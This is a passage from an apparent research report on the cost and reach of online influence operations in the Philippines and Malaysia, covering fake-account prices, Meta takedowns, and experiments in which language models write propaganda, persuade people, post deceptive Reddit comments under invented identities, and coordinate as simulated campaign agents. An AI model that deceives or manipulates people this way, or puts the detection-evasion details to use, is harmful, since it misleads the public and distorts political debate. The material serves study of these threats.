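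When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21 per cent of the time and another's more than 90 per cent. Numbers from physical SIM cards work better than virtual ones, which platforms have learned to recognise. If a buyer has to pay for failures, an 8-cent verification that works 21 per cent of the time costs about 38 cents per successful verification, which is still very little.

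A government can raise the price of a verification by making SIM cards harder to get. Verifications averaged $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must prove where they live, and 26 cents in the United States. Malaysia has required identification for years and was planning in late 2025 to limit citizens to two prepaid cards from each phone company. With 12 companies, one person could still hold 24 cards. An influence operation can also avoid local SIM rules by registering its Facebook accounts with foreign numbers, which other users do not see.

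They cannot do this as easily on WhatsApp and Telegram, where the phone number reveals the country. The Cambridge researchers looked at the 30 days before 61 national elections and found that prices rose by an average of 15 per cent for WhatsApp and 12 per cent for Telegram, but found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. The researchers attribute the rise to demand from influence operations. If they are right, local numbers run short before elections, and better text does not relieve the shortage. But 15 per cent of $1.42 is only 21 cents, so a funded campaign would hardly notice.

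An account that has only passed verification is also worth much less than one that looks like a real person's. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found ready-made Facebook accounts for about 9 euro cents each. The Philippine troll manager Bayawan valued his at 200 pesos each, more than 30 times as much. The difference presumably reflects the work of building personas and followings. A language model could write the profiles and everyday posts, but collecting friends would still take time.

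Platforms destroy that investment when they remove an account. Five weeks after the NATO centre's purchases, an average of 50.4 per cent of the fake accounts were gone, compared with 13 per cent in the 2024 test. Facebook had removed 39 per cent, Instagram 22 per cent and TikTok 4 per cent. At Facebook's rate, an operator with 500 basic accounts would lose 195 and could replace them for about €17. At Bayawan's valuation, the same loss would come to 39,000 pesos, or about $700, and the operator would also have to find new friends for each replacement account.

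Software can now do much of the routine work besides writing the text. The NATO centre's team set up a system that ran without human intervention. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote posts, other AI tools made pictures and videos, and a commercial scheduling service published them on every platform in the test. The researchers also managed to register accounts automatically on TikTok, Instagram, X and YouTube, but Facebook, the main platform for Philippine campaigns, immediately suspended the accounts they created this way.

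These results raise r for operations that can work this way, because they save labour on posting as well as drafting. But the system published posts on its own accounts, which is easier than finding a hostile thread and answering it in character, and the researchers had bought the likes and comments. Automated posting still saves labour if nobody follows the accounts, but it doesn't gain readers.

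In the NATO centre's results, advertising was the cheapest way to reach real readers. Using fake accounts they had bought, the researchers spent €130 on advertisements and received 206,234 views, or about €0.63 per thousand. Gaw and colleagues estimated that an average Facebook influencer in the 2022 Philippine election, with about 205,000 followers, would charge 14,752 pesos (around $270) for one post. The influencer looks more expensive per view, especially since not every follower sees a post. But the advertisements drew only 200 likes, fewer than one per thousand views, and an influencer's followers presumably pay more attention and trust the source more. The advertisements were also non-political, and a platform might check political ones more strictly.

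Other operators reach existing audiences without paying for them. Cyabra, a company that analyses fake accounts and contributed to the NATO centre's study, reports that recent campaigns rely less on large closed networks and more on comments under posts by journalists and influencers. It attributes this shift to AI tools that find suitable posts and write matching replies. Malaysian cybertroopers have long worked in the comment sections of news sites, but automation could let a small team comment in more threads. In this case, cheap, varied text would increase reach, at least until readers or moderators noticed.

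The strategist Rosa charged up to a million pesos a month, about $18,000, for a moderate operation. Basic accounts, fake likes and machine-written text could together cost a small fraction of that. The rest of her fee must be profit or payment for people's time, genuine audiences, political judgement and discretion. A language model can reduce the time people spend and perhaps help with the judgement, but it does not supply phone numbers, a page that people have followed for years or a middleman who keeps the client's name secret.

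### Attention as the limit

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) raise a broader objection to the cost argument in *Misinformation reloaded?* They argue that making more misinformation has little effect because people's demand for it and attention to it are limited. Extra supply would spread further only if people wanted misinformation they could not find, or if there were too little of it. They see no evidence of either. False stories are already free and plentiful, yet most internet users see few of them, and a small, very active group with strong partisan views or little trust in institutions consumes most of what circulates.

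They make a similar argument about quality. Most people get their news from a handful of well-known outlets, so they would not notice if misleading articles elsewhere became more convincing. AI can also improve reliable news, which is so much more common that, they calculate, misinformation's gain in appeal would have to be 20 to 100 times larger than reliable news's gain to outweigh it. For messages tailored to individuals, they say "the cost of reaching people with misinformation, rather than the cost of creating it" is still a bottleneck.

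The price evidence, including the Philippine interviews, supports them on the cost of creation, which was low even before language models.

But their argument is weaker against paid commentary than against false news. A reader has to look for a false news site, or at least click on it, while a commentator's message appears under a story the reader has already chosen, so it reaches people who weren't looking for it. Much of it also isn't misinformation in their sense. "The people are fed up" is an opinion, and the deception lies in who is posting it and how many people seem to agree. The ratio of 20 to 100 compares false content with reliable content, so it is of little use for judging a thread in which invented people outnumber real ones.

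The limit on attention is also less reassuring for an individual politician than for the public as a whole. A candidate who fills more of the comment threads may draw attention away from a rival, even if nobody spends more time reading about politics. If the rival bought the same software, this advantage would disappear and both would be paying for no gain. Cheap text makes it more likely that rivals will do this, because nearly everyone can afford it.

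Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and they cannot rule out greater harm elsewhere. This limitation matters for Malaysia, where one coalition nearly monopolised traditional media for decades, and for the Philippines, where much campaigning happens on Facebook. But weak media could make either cheap text or access to audiences more valuable, so the limitation does not by itself favour the cost argument.

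They also set aside the possibility that chatbots could form relationships with many people and later feed them misinformation, which they considered entirely speculative in 2023. This is close to one of the new tactics that Goldstein and colleagues had predicted, and labour could well limit its reach, because a commentator who can paste one sentence into a hundred threads still cannot hold a hundred private conversations at once. A language model can hold them all at negligible cost. Cost models do not measure whether those conversations would change anyone's mind.

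## Platform takedowns and network studies: what the accounts did and whom they reached

Platforms publish follower counts for some of the networks they remove, and researchers have counted posts from others. One network's pages had 3.6 million followers, while some pages in another had fewer than 200. Most of this evidence concerns operations that people ran by hand, so it offers a baseline for judging what language models add.

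### Four networks that Meta removed

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, bans organised efforts to manipulate public debate that depend on fake accounts, which it calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour. It applies the ban based on how the accounts behave, regardless of whether their posts are true.

*Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From the Philippines* (Gleicher, 2019) linked one network to Nic Gabunada, who had run social media for Duterte's 2016 campaign. *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior* (Gleicher, 2020) announced the removal of two more networks. One had links to the Philippine military and police, and people in China ran the other, which focused on the Philippines and its neighbours. *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Agranovich et al., 2022) described a fourth network, which Meta linked to the Royal Malaysia Police.

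| Network and year of removal | Facebook accounts | Instagram accounts | Pages | Page followers | Advertising | Basis of attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabunada, 2019 | 68 | 25 | 67 | 3.6 million | $59,000 | Meta's own investigation, helped by published reporting, found links to a network he organised |
| Philippine military and police, 2020 | 64 | 33 | 32 | 209,000 | $1,300 | After a tip from the news site Rappler and civil society groups, Meta found links to both forces |
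| China, 2020 | 155 | 6 | 11 | 133,000 | $60 | Meta's own investigation found links to individuals in Fujian province |
| Royal Malaysia Police, 2022 | 596 | 72 | 180 | 427,000 | $6,000 | After a tip from researchers at Clemson University, Meta found links to the police |

The number of fake accounts in a network is a poor guide to the size of its audience. The Malaysian police network had almost nine times as many Facebook accounts as Gabunada's, but only about an eighth as many page followers. Gabunada's network had roughly 54,000 followers per page, compared with 12,000 for the Chinese network, 6,500 for the Philippine military and police network, and 2,400 for the Malaysian one. The true averages are higher, because Meta counts someone who follows several of a network's pages only once. The Philippines has more than three times as many people as Malaysia, but that explains only a small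 part of the more than twentyfold difference between Gabunada's network and the Malaysian one.

Advertising doesn't explain the gap either. Gabunada's network and the Malaysian one both spent about a cent and a half on ads per page follower, and the Chinese network attracted 133,000 followers after spending almost nothing. But these figures include only what the operators paid Meta, not wages or any money that went to the owners of popular pages.

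None of the four announcements explains what the links to the people or institutions consisted of. The military case has the best independent support, because Meta gave researchers at the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) early access to part of the network. DFRLab's *Facebook removes inauthentic assets linked to the Philippine military* (2020) found that many of the accounts appeared to belong to serving soldiers. One of them was Alexandre Cabales, chief of the Army Social Media Center and registered owner of Kalinaw News, a website that an army regiment openly ran and many of the disguised pages promoted.

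The public evidence against the Malaysian police is weaker. The accounts posted more on weekdays and stopped at lunchtime, which suggests that the people running them worked office hours but doesn't show who employed them. The Clemson researchers at first suspected that the activity came from China. The police denied involvement, according to Marketing-Interactive.

### What follower counts do not prove

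Follower counts don't measure how many people saw a network's posts. A follower may be a fake account, and a real follower may never see a given post or may have joined for something other than politics. Gabunada's network included fan pages for Korean pop stars and the basketball player LeBron James. *Nic Gabunada's amazing social media network* (Tordesillas, 2019) reports an analysis by the research firm Graphika, which found that such pages made up about 12 per cent of the set and occasionally slipped in pro-government news. Some had started as political pages, including "Suportang Duterte EVER", which became "Suportang James EVER". The 3.6 million followers therefore include people who followed a page for one subject before it began posting about another.

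Accounts with many followers can still generate little engagement. In Malaysia's 2022 election, a Barisan Nasional candidate in Johor paid anonymous Twitter influencers to post his campaign hashtag, according to Fulcrum's *Online Political Campaigning During Malaysia's GE15*. One influencer with 37,700 followers charged as little as RM5 a tweet. During the two-week campaign, 33 accounts with a combined 343,000 followers used the hashtag 352 times, but the campaign received only 18 retweets.

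At RM5 each, all 352 tweets would have cost RM1,760, less than the monthly pay that Nazri reported for one ordinary cybertrooper, and it isn't clear that all 33 accounts were paid. The tweets apparently had little value, though some people will have read them without sharing them. The candidate lost, as did the two other politicians in the study who hired such influencers, though they could have lost for many other reasons.

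Likes are even easier to fake. Nimmo and colleagues at Meta describe an Israeli public relations firm that seems to have bought likes partly to show its clients that its campaigns were working. InfinitUs, the Chinese embassy's contractor in Manila, may have had a similar motive. Graphika noticed that videos on the TikTok channel of Ni Hao Manila, the outlet InfinitUs designed, had hundreds of likes but no comments.

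Video views come somewhat closer to measuring attention, and they make the Philippine military's network look more successful than its 209,000 followers suggest. The 23 pages DFRLab studied posted 374 videos in five years, which drew 25 million views, about 67,000 each. Only about 10 million of those views came directly from the pages' own posts, so other people's shares presumably supplied much of the rest. A view can last a few seconds, and one person may account for many. Even so, an operation run by hand could reach many people without a large following.

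### Counting copied posts

Researchers also can't tell from follower counts whether accounts worked together. To find out, they usually look for several accounts that post the same thing.

Johns and Cheong studied tweets about Bersih, a Malaysian movement for clean elections that held a mass rally in Kuala Lumpur on 28 April 2012. After removing any that their software had collected twice, they had 54,790 tweets that used the hashtag #bersih that day. They searched these for identical or similar wording from different accounts and found 36 users who had sent 1,117 such messages, about 2 per cent of the total.

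Hundreds of the messages looked like ordinary opinions when read one at a time, such as a complaint that the rally would cost taxi drivers their income. At least 175 others followed a template. They began "joining #bersih means", gave a reason such as sin or lawbreaking, and usually ended by telling people not to join. Whoever wrote the template could produce a new message by changing half a sentence, so these operators could vary their text with little effort a decade before ChatGPT.

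The method can detect copying but not payment, since volunteers also pass slogans around. It also can't measure how many people read the tweets. Johns interviewed 29 young Malaysians between 2016 and 2018, and their answers give some idea of how readers reacted to this kind of activity. Several had stopped discussing politics on Twitter. One recalled a lot of spam under something he had retweeted, and two students said it was safer to talk offline. None described being persuaded. The interviewees were ethnic Chinese and also feared prosecution under Malaysia's sedition law, so the spam was only one of their reasons for keeping quiet.

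Ten years later, coordinated posts made up a similar share of the political discussion examined in *Social Media Monitoring of Malaysia's 15th General Election* (Hamzah, Naidu and colleagues, 2023), a study for a Malaysian press freedom group. The researchers collected 99,563 messages about race, religion, royalty, gender and migrants from the weeks around the November 2022 vote. Trained monitors attributed 2,623 of them (2.6 per cent) to suspicious accounts. Most of these were on Twitter, where the monitors could use a program that scores accounts for automated behaviour. On the other platforms they relied on signs such as strange or very long usernames and could not tell bots from cybertroopers.

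Hamzah and colleagues concluded that these accounts had no significant effect on the discussion and that ordinary users did most to amplify hateful messages. Elsewhere they infer that a little coordinated activity is enough to get people to share such messages. These statements are hard to reconcile, and to choose between them researchers would have to trace who saw a coordinated post before writing their own. The raw numbers fit the first better. The highest count the monitors recorded on any platform was 2.5 million views, likes, shares and comments, for a TikTok video that Hadi Awang, the president of PAS, posted under his own name.

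Some evidence for the second comes from the Philippines. Hosamane and Garimella (2025), in *Hate Speech Campaigns in the 2016 Philippine Elections on Facebook*, found that ordinary users exposed to hate speech from very active troll accounts began to behave the same way. If the trolls caused this, a count of their own posts understates their influence. However, the users who came across trolls may already have been the most engaged in the election and the most likely to grow hostile as it went on.

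### Coordination between elections

Copying also occurred outside election campaigns. In *From polls to persistence*, Fenis, Agonos and Figueroa (2027) studied Philippine Facebook pages from June 2022 to May 2024, the first two years of the Marcos presidency. They looked for pages that posted the same links, text or images at nearly the same moment and had other ties to one another. They found 14 communities, with clusters of two to 30 pages. These published 1,387 posts but only 356 different messages, so each message appeared about four times on average. The average delay between accounts was 61.71 seconds.

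Few people responded to the posts. Fenis and colleagues interpret the low engagement as deliberate, since they think the pages were meant to create an illusion of consensus and to show political patrons that the campaign machinery was still running. This fits what brokers have said about having to prove their worth to clients. But a network that tried and failed to interest people would look the same, and only the operators or their clients could say whether the low engagement was intended.

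Between 2022 and 2023, nearly half of the best-connected pages disappeared or changed their names. A page keeps its followers when it changes its name, which suggests that the owners cared more about keeping their audience than the 356 messages, since they could have rewritten those in a few days.

### Filling somebody else's thread

A commentator who posts in other people's threads does not need followers, because the page that published the post already has readers. Thread flooding should therefore be measured by the operation's share of the comments a reader sees rather than by its follower counts.

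Researchers have rarely counted the share of replies that come from attacking accounts. Fulcrum's *Increased Cybertrooper Activity in Malaysia’s State Elections and Increased Voter Apathy* describes the attacks on MUDA, a youth-focused party that stood against its own coalition partners in August 2023. Most of the party's tweets drew a flood of complaints and attacks from accounts that favoured the coalition, which often overwhelmed the party's defenders. The researchers identified cybertroopers by their anonymity and strong partisanship, but acknowledged that they could not easily tell paid accounts from diehard supporters. They give no figure for the attackers' share of the replies.

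Meta did count the accounts commenting on one thread, in its investigation of the Russian group Cyber Front Z. In March 2022 the group targeted a post by Finland's defence minister. Of the 255 accounts that commented, the group ran just over 20, and almost 200 were Ukrainian. Nimmo and colleagues note that the group's workers mostly wrote original comments, which often answered the post above them. Writing original text did not keep the workers from being outnumbered or protect their accounts. Meta's automated systems disabled more than half of their Instagram accounts soon after they were created.

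Coordinated accounts can fill smaller comment threads much more easily. DFRLab's *Two coordinated networks, one domestic, one foreign, target the same Philippine Facebook pages* (30 June 2026) describes two operations that independently targeted the pages of left-wing Filipino activists. Under one post by the League of Filipino Students, every visible comment came from one operation or the other.

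The domestic operation tried to discredit the activists by targeting 27 pages and accusing their owners of working for the country's communist insurgency. This practice, known as red-tagging, often precedes harassment or violence. The operation's profiles were especially active after 19 April 2026, when soldiers killed two university students, among others, in a clash with rebels. The army said that everyone killed was a combatant, while student groups said the two were civilians. The protests that followed drew people to the activists' pages, where the operation had already posted comments.

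The other operation used the activists' threads to attack President Marcos and promote Sara Duterte, not to attack the activists themselves. It belonged to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese network that Meta has attributed to Chinese law enforcement. DFRLab identified 50 of its profiles in these threads. While the activists were mourning the students, most of the profiles posted about corruption and the country's leaders. Two displayed the logo of a Telegram shop that sells Facebook profiles, which was probably one of the operation's suppliers.

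Both operations posted formulaic comments and AI-generated images, so neither seems to have put much effort into its wording. They needed a supply of accounts that could comment in the threads. Some activists had restricted comments to long-standing followers, but the fake profiles got around this by liking the page first. DFRLab did not measure how many people read the comments or what those readers thought of them.

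The same operations did badly at building their own audiences. Five of the domestic operation's six pages posed as exposés of particular student, farming or fishing groups, and the sixth was a general anti-communist page. At least one of the six had fewer than 200 followers. Spamouflage ran two Facebook groups, and had apparently acquired one by taking over an administrator's profile. It renamed that group "Philippines fact sharing", posted a protest video there and used bots to like the video, but no real users joined in.

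DFRLab has moderate confidence that the domestic pages were connected to or supported by the army's 2nd Civil-Military Operations Battalion or people affiliated with it. The evidence is circumstantial. For instance, a page for one of the battalion's companies followed two of the network's obscure pages, and some accounts that engaged with the network listed military employers. DFRLab does not claim that the armed forces ordered the activity, and it cannot rule out that enthusiastic supporters or a private contractor ran it.

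### Why some networks had an audience

Some networks that repeated text had followers and others didn't. Pages in the Philippine military's 2020 network posted identical photographs and captions within a minute of one another, and the largest page had almost 60,000 followers. The pages that Fenis and colleagues studied copied in much the same way but drew little response. Cyber Front Z, which wrote original comments, also drew little response.

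An account's age helps it build an audience, but less than one might expect. The military's pages had been gaining followers since 2015, whereas the six pages of the 2026 domestic operation were at most about two months old when DFRLab captured them that April. But most of Gabunada's pages dated from 2017, so they gained their audience in about two years. The group that Spamouflage took over had existed since 2020, and its age did not help the new owners.

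Official ties also do little to explain why some networks drew more followers than others. The Malaysian network had the lowest average following of the four, despite its apparent links to a national police force. In the Philippines, the state news agency promoted Hands Off Our Children, a supposed mothers' movement whose page belonged to the military's network. The page reached about 20,000 followers, which is respectable but far below the average for Gabunada's network. An official connection can supply salaried staff and perhaps some protection, but neither makes people want to follow a page.

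The evidence suggests that the accounts mostly reached people who already supported the politicians they promoted. Gabunada's pages mostly promoted President Duterte, who had a large and enthusiastic following. The Chinese network ran pages aimed at different countries, which allows a comparison. *Operation Naval Gazing* (Nimmo, Eib and Ronzaud, 2020) found that two of its pages focused on the Philippines, where it promoted the Duterte family, had about 57,000 and 40,000 followers. A page that criticised Donald Trump had no followers. A group for supporters of Pete Buttigieg, an American presidential candidate, had two members, both run by the operation.

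The comparison is imperfect because the Philippine work began earlier and the operation put little effort into its American accounts. But Trump and Buttigieg had plenty of critics and supporters who could have joined, so a popular subject is evidently not enough without the work and local knowledge that the Philippine pages also had.

A page can also attract people with non-political content and introduce politics later, as the anonymous influencers in Manila did. *Cloaked Politics*, a University of the Philippines study reported on by Rappler, found that non-political Facebook pages shared partisan material during the 2022 presidential election. The fan pages in Gabunada's network worked similarly. None of these ways of reaching an audience requires much political text, although a language model could help a page owner keep up a steady supply of jokes and quotes.

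Four removals and a handful of studies are too little evidence to tell these explanations apart reliably. Nobody outside Meta can check how many of Gabunada's 3.6 million followers were real.

### The networks nobody caught

All this evidence comes from operations that somebody noticed, and those operations were probably not typical. The searches by Johns and Cheong and by Fenis and colleagues relied heavily on duplicate posts, so they were bound to find operators who copied text. A team that reworded every message, by hand or with a language model, would have been much harder to find. Paid commentators may seem to reuse text as a rule partly because researchers find them by looking for duplicates.

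Meta's definition creates another gap because it requires fake accounts to be central to the operation. An influencer like Georgina in Manila has a real page with real followers and hides only who is paying her. Monitors of Malaysia's 2022 election looked for odd usernames, so they would have missed her too. After that election, TikTok videos warned of a repeat of the country's deadly 1969 race riots, and Mustaffa (2022), in *Rage Clicks, Hatebomb and the New World Order*, found that some were labelled as paid partnerships. Without the label, they would have looked like any young person's opinion. Removals therefore probably under-represent the part of the business that had the largest genuine audiences and that Philippine clients paid most for.

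How soon a platform removes a network also affects how successful the network looks. Before the Philippine election of May 2022, Meta's investigators removed about 10,000 accounts for artificially boosting posts, including political ones. Automated detection then led them to more than 15,000 others, in clusters that were less than six months old on average. Those accounts had little time to gain followers, whereas Gabunada's network had run advertisements for five years before Meta removed it. A small following may mean that the public wasn't interested or that the platform acted quickly.

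Original text could matter most for avoiding detection. Meta uses automated systems against repetitive spam, but usually needs expert investigators to uncover more careful deception. It classed Cyber Front Z as the careful kind partly because the unique comments were a sign of deliberate, laborious work. A language model could write unique comments without that labour, but this helps only where the platform is looking for copies.

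Meta may be looking for these networks less than it used to, as the journalist Regine Cabato suspected during the 2025 elections. PCIJ's *Rewriting reality* (2025) reports that after Duterte's arrest in March of that year, Philstar.com mapped some 200 Facebook accounts that pasted the same message calling the arrest a kidnapping. Outsiders are also losing the means to check. According to the Influence Industry Project, funding cuts have hit the Manila office of Internews, a non-profit that supported research on influence operations. DFRLab says that Meta's decision to hide information about who shared a post has made it harder to trace where the material spreads. Researchers may therefore report fewer networks in the next few years even if the number of networks has not fallen.

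## Experiments on persuasion by language models and coordination among them

Researchers who study removed accounts can rarely tell whether a post failed because of its wording or because hardly anyone saw it. In an experiment, researchers choose the wording and show it to people, so experiments are the best evidence of how a language model's text can affect readers. They provide little evidence about the bottleneck of reaching an audience, because the researchers supply one.

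### Propaganda articles

In an early test, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) took six short articles from covert campaigns that probably served the Russian or Iranian state. For each article, they gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model that is now far out of date, a sentence or two containing the article's main point and three propaganda articles on other subjects to imitate. GPT-3 then wrote three new articles on each topic.

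In December 2021, researchers surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each person read articles on two of six topics and gave an opinion on the other four without reading about them.

| What people had read | Share who agreed with the main claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, unchecked | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, minus two of the 18 that missed the point | 45.6% |
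| GPT-3's articles, written from better instructions | 46.4% |
| The best of those articles on each topic | 52.7% |

With either a quick check or better instructions, the difference between GPT-3 and the original propaganda was small enough to be due to chance. The 52.7 per cent is weaker evidence that GPT-3 could do better than people, because the researchers used the survey results to pick the best article on each topic. Some of the winners were probably lucky, and a propagandist would have to choose before knowing how readers responded.

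Both kinds of article had large effects partly because of their topics. Probably few Americans had a firm view on whether Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the border wall with Mexico, whereas most Malaysians already had an opinion of Najib.

Later comparisons also found AI text about as persuasive as human text. In the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI reported that GPT-4o's articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, though they did better in three of 12 cases. In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues studied DC Weekly, a website in a state-backed disinformation campaign. After the site began using AI, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects. Schroeder and colleagues cite the study as evidence that propagandists can expand their output without losing credibility.

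Short texts are closer to what paid commentators write. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes an experiment in which 697 people in five English-speaking countries judged tweets. They could not tell GPT-3's tweets from real users' tweets, and they were slightly worse at spotting falsehoods written by GPT-3 (a score of 0.89) than those written by real users (0.92).

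A language model could therefore do most of a propaganda writer's job, at least in English, before ChatGPT existed. A model that passed these tests might still have failed at the Filipino slang that strategists in Manila relied on. Even where it succeeded, the client got text about as persuasive as before for less work, which would lower the cost of an operation more than it would increase its effect.

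### Conversations

A propagandist could also have a language model argue with people one at a time. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

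GPT-4.5 shifted opinion by about 10.5 points in conversation, compared with about 7 points for a 200-word message that it had written. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect. Hackenburg and colleagues also measured what made a model more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a written message (GPT-4.5) | 3.6 |
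| GPT-4o's March 2025 version instead of its August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| A second program that picked the most promising reply (openly available models) | 2.3 |
| Instructions to supply facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Adapting the argument to the individual | 0.4 |

The second program had learned from 56,283 earlier conversations which replies tended to change minds. It raised the persuasive effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as the older GPT-4o's. A broker could run a model of that size privately.

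The models persuaded mainly by presenting many facts, or claims that looked like facts. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, but the most persuasive settings also produced more errors. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent otherwise. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims. The most persuasive combination of methods had an estimated effect of 15.9 points overall and 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

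*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) extended this line of work from policy opinions to conspiracy theories.

The small gain from personal tailoring counts against one of the tactics that forecasters expected in 2023, writing a different message for every reader. It is less clear whether it also counts against the tactic of the Philippine teams that adapted their accounts to whole online communities in order to sound like members, which the British experiment did not test.

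Participants spent an average of nine minutes in these conversations. They seem to have found the discussion interesting, since they could have left after two exchanges and still been paid, but they had signed up for a survey. Hackenburg and colleagues consider it a "critical bottleneck" that people may not sustain such demanding political discussions in ordinary life. An operation can therefore produce arguments at almost no cost and still fail to find people who will discuss them.

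### AI comments on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI-written comments on people who did not know they were in an experiment. From November 2024 to March 2025 they ran accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to a comment that makes them reconsider.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's own summary, describes how the system worked. The system screened out posts that required recent knowledge and generated 16 replies to each of the others. A language model then chose the best reply through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content before it was posted from one of the team's accounts.

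Replies based only on the post earned deltas 17 per cent of the time. When the system also inferred the author's age, gender, politics and other traits from past posts, the rate was 18 per cent, so personal tailoring again added little. The rate was 9 per cent for replies from a model trained to imitate the forum's successful comments, and about 3 per cent for human comments.

The comparison with humans is the weakest part, because the team randomly assigned posts among the three AI methods but not between AI and human commenters. The team dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts because they had disappeared from the forum. If people who received no convincing reply were more likely to delete their posts, the AI's success rate is too high. The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or 7.7 per cent, presumably because its count includes follow-up replies and comments on deleted posts.

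Some of the comments also relied on false identities. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Paid commentators invent identities too, so the deception makes the experiment more realistic, but it also makes it impossible to tell how much of the comments' success came from their arguments.

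The team reported that forum members never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. But Reddit's spam filters eventually hid the posts of 21 of the 34 accounts, according to Administrata's repost of the 404 Media story. A platform can therefore recognise an operator's accounts as suspicious even when their comments are convincing.

The university's ethics committee had approved the study, but the people the team tried to persuade had not agreed to take part. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval and gave the principal investigator a warning. According to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*, Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university said the researchers would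 not publish the results, so outsiders may never be able to check them in full.

### What a crowd of comments does

People who post on r/ChangeMyView have asked for counterarguments and have a reason to read them, unlike somebody scrolling through a flooded thread on a Malaysian news site. A comment there such as "the people are fed up" contains no argument, and if it influences readers, it does so by making an opinion look common. People who counter propaganda in Taiwan told Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *Generative Propaganda*, that they saw deception as one part of a broader effort to distort how widespread certain views appear.

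Psychologists tested how the apparent number of people who hold a view affects readers well before chatbots could write the comments. In *Science by social media* (Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues, 2019), 393 Americans read a blog post that either accepted or rejected the science of climate change, followed by ten comments from invented users who all took the same side. Participants then estimated how many out of 100 readers of the post would support its argument.

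When the comments agreed with the pro-science post, the average estimate was 65, and when they disagreed it was 48. The post that rejected the science produced almost the same gap, 64 versus 48. Readers also supported a post more when the comments did. The comments had no direct effect on what the full sample believed about climate change, but they did affect the beliefs of the 183 people who had spent a plausible amount of time reading them. Most of the others had skimmed or turned to something else, even though they were earning a reward for taking part.

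In a statistical model, the comments seemed to have a small indirect effect on everyone by changing the perceived consensus, which in turn changed beliefs. Hostile comments under the pro-science post lowered acceptance of the science by an estimated 0.13 points on a five-point scale.

An operation may need even fewer than ten comments. Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2021), in *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, showed 2,353 people forged pro-Russian comments under news items on subjects such as the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy. Each item had just two forged comments, according to EUvsDisinfo, whose summary concludes that "online astroturfing works". A related study, *Forged Examples as Disinformation* (Zerback and Töpfl, 2021), found that a few forged comments could bias readers' idea of public opinion. Only one of three kinds of advance warning helped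 protect readers, and its effect soon faded.

At the 15 comments an hour assumed in the cost calculation, one person could write ten in 40 minutes, so a shortage of text would not have stopped anyone from flooding a thread like these. But the forged comments had little or no competition. Lewandowsky and colleagues leave open whether a single dissenter would break the appearance of consensus, or whether it would survive even if only 70 per cent of the comments were supportive. If one dissenter is enough to break it, an operation on a busy page has to crowd out nearly all the real commenters, as happened under the League of Filipino Students' post in 2026. Even filling 70 per cent of a busy thread takes many accounts, and many distinct comments if moderators delete copies.

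Comments also seem to influence readers more than the fake likes that brokers sell do, which gives clients a reason to pay for even dull comments. Studies cited in *Ideological differences in engagement in public debate on Twitter* found that comments under news articles influenced perceived public opinion more than counts of likes and dislikes did.

Changing what people think is harder. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), 391 people read three comments from peers on universal basic income, penalty shoot-outs or weight-loss drugs. Their opinions hardly changed overall, moving slightly towards the middle. The experiment imitated an ordinary debate rather than many comments arguing for one side. Opinions moved further in *An experimental study of the influence of anonymous information on social media* (2025), where anonymous influence led a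 less popular interpretation of an inkblot to overtake the most popular one. But people have no stake in how an inkblot is interpreted, unlike voters choosing a president.

Outside the laboratory, *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement* compared Twitter users who had interacted with bots during climate protests with similar users who had not. Contact with bots worsened the mood of the protests' supporters and of neutral users, but not of opponents. Unlike several of the young Malaysians whom Johns interviewed, the supporters did not fall silent and if anything posted more.

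### Simulated campaigns

A flood of posts requires several accounts to support one another, and in human teams coordinators arrange this. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do it without coordinators. The researchers built a small imitation of Twitter with 50 agents. Ten were operators instructed to promote a candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, based on profiles from the 2020 American election, and half of them were sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed.

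The operators worked under three conditions. In the first, they knew only the goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they held a private discussion every five rounds, reviewed their results and received a ranked list of the best suggestions. The researchers ran each version three times, for 50 rounds each time.

| | Goal only | Goal and teammates | Goal, teammates and joint planning |
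|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operators' re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Original posts that contained the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Re-shares by ordinary users per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
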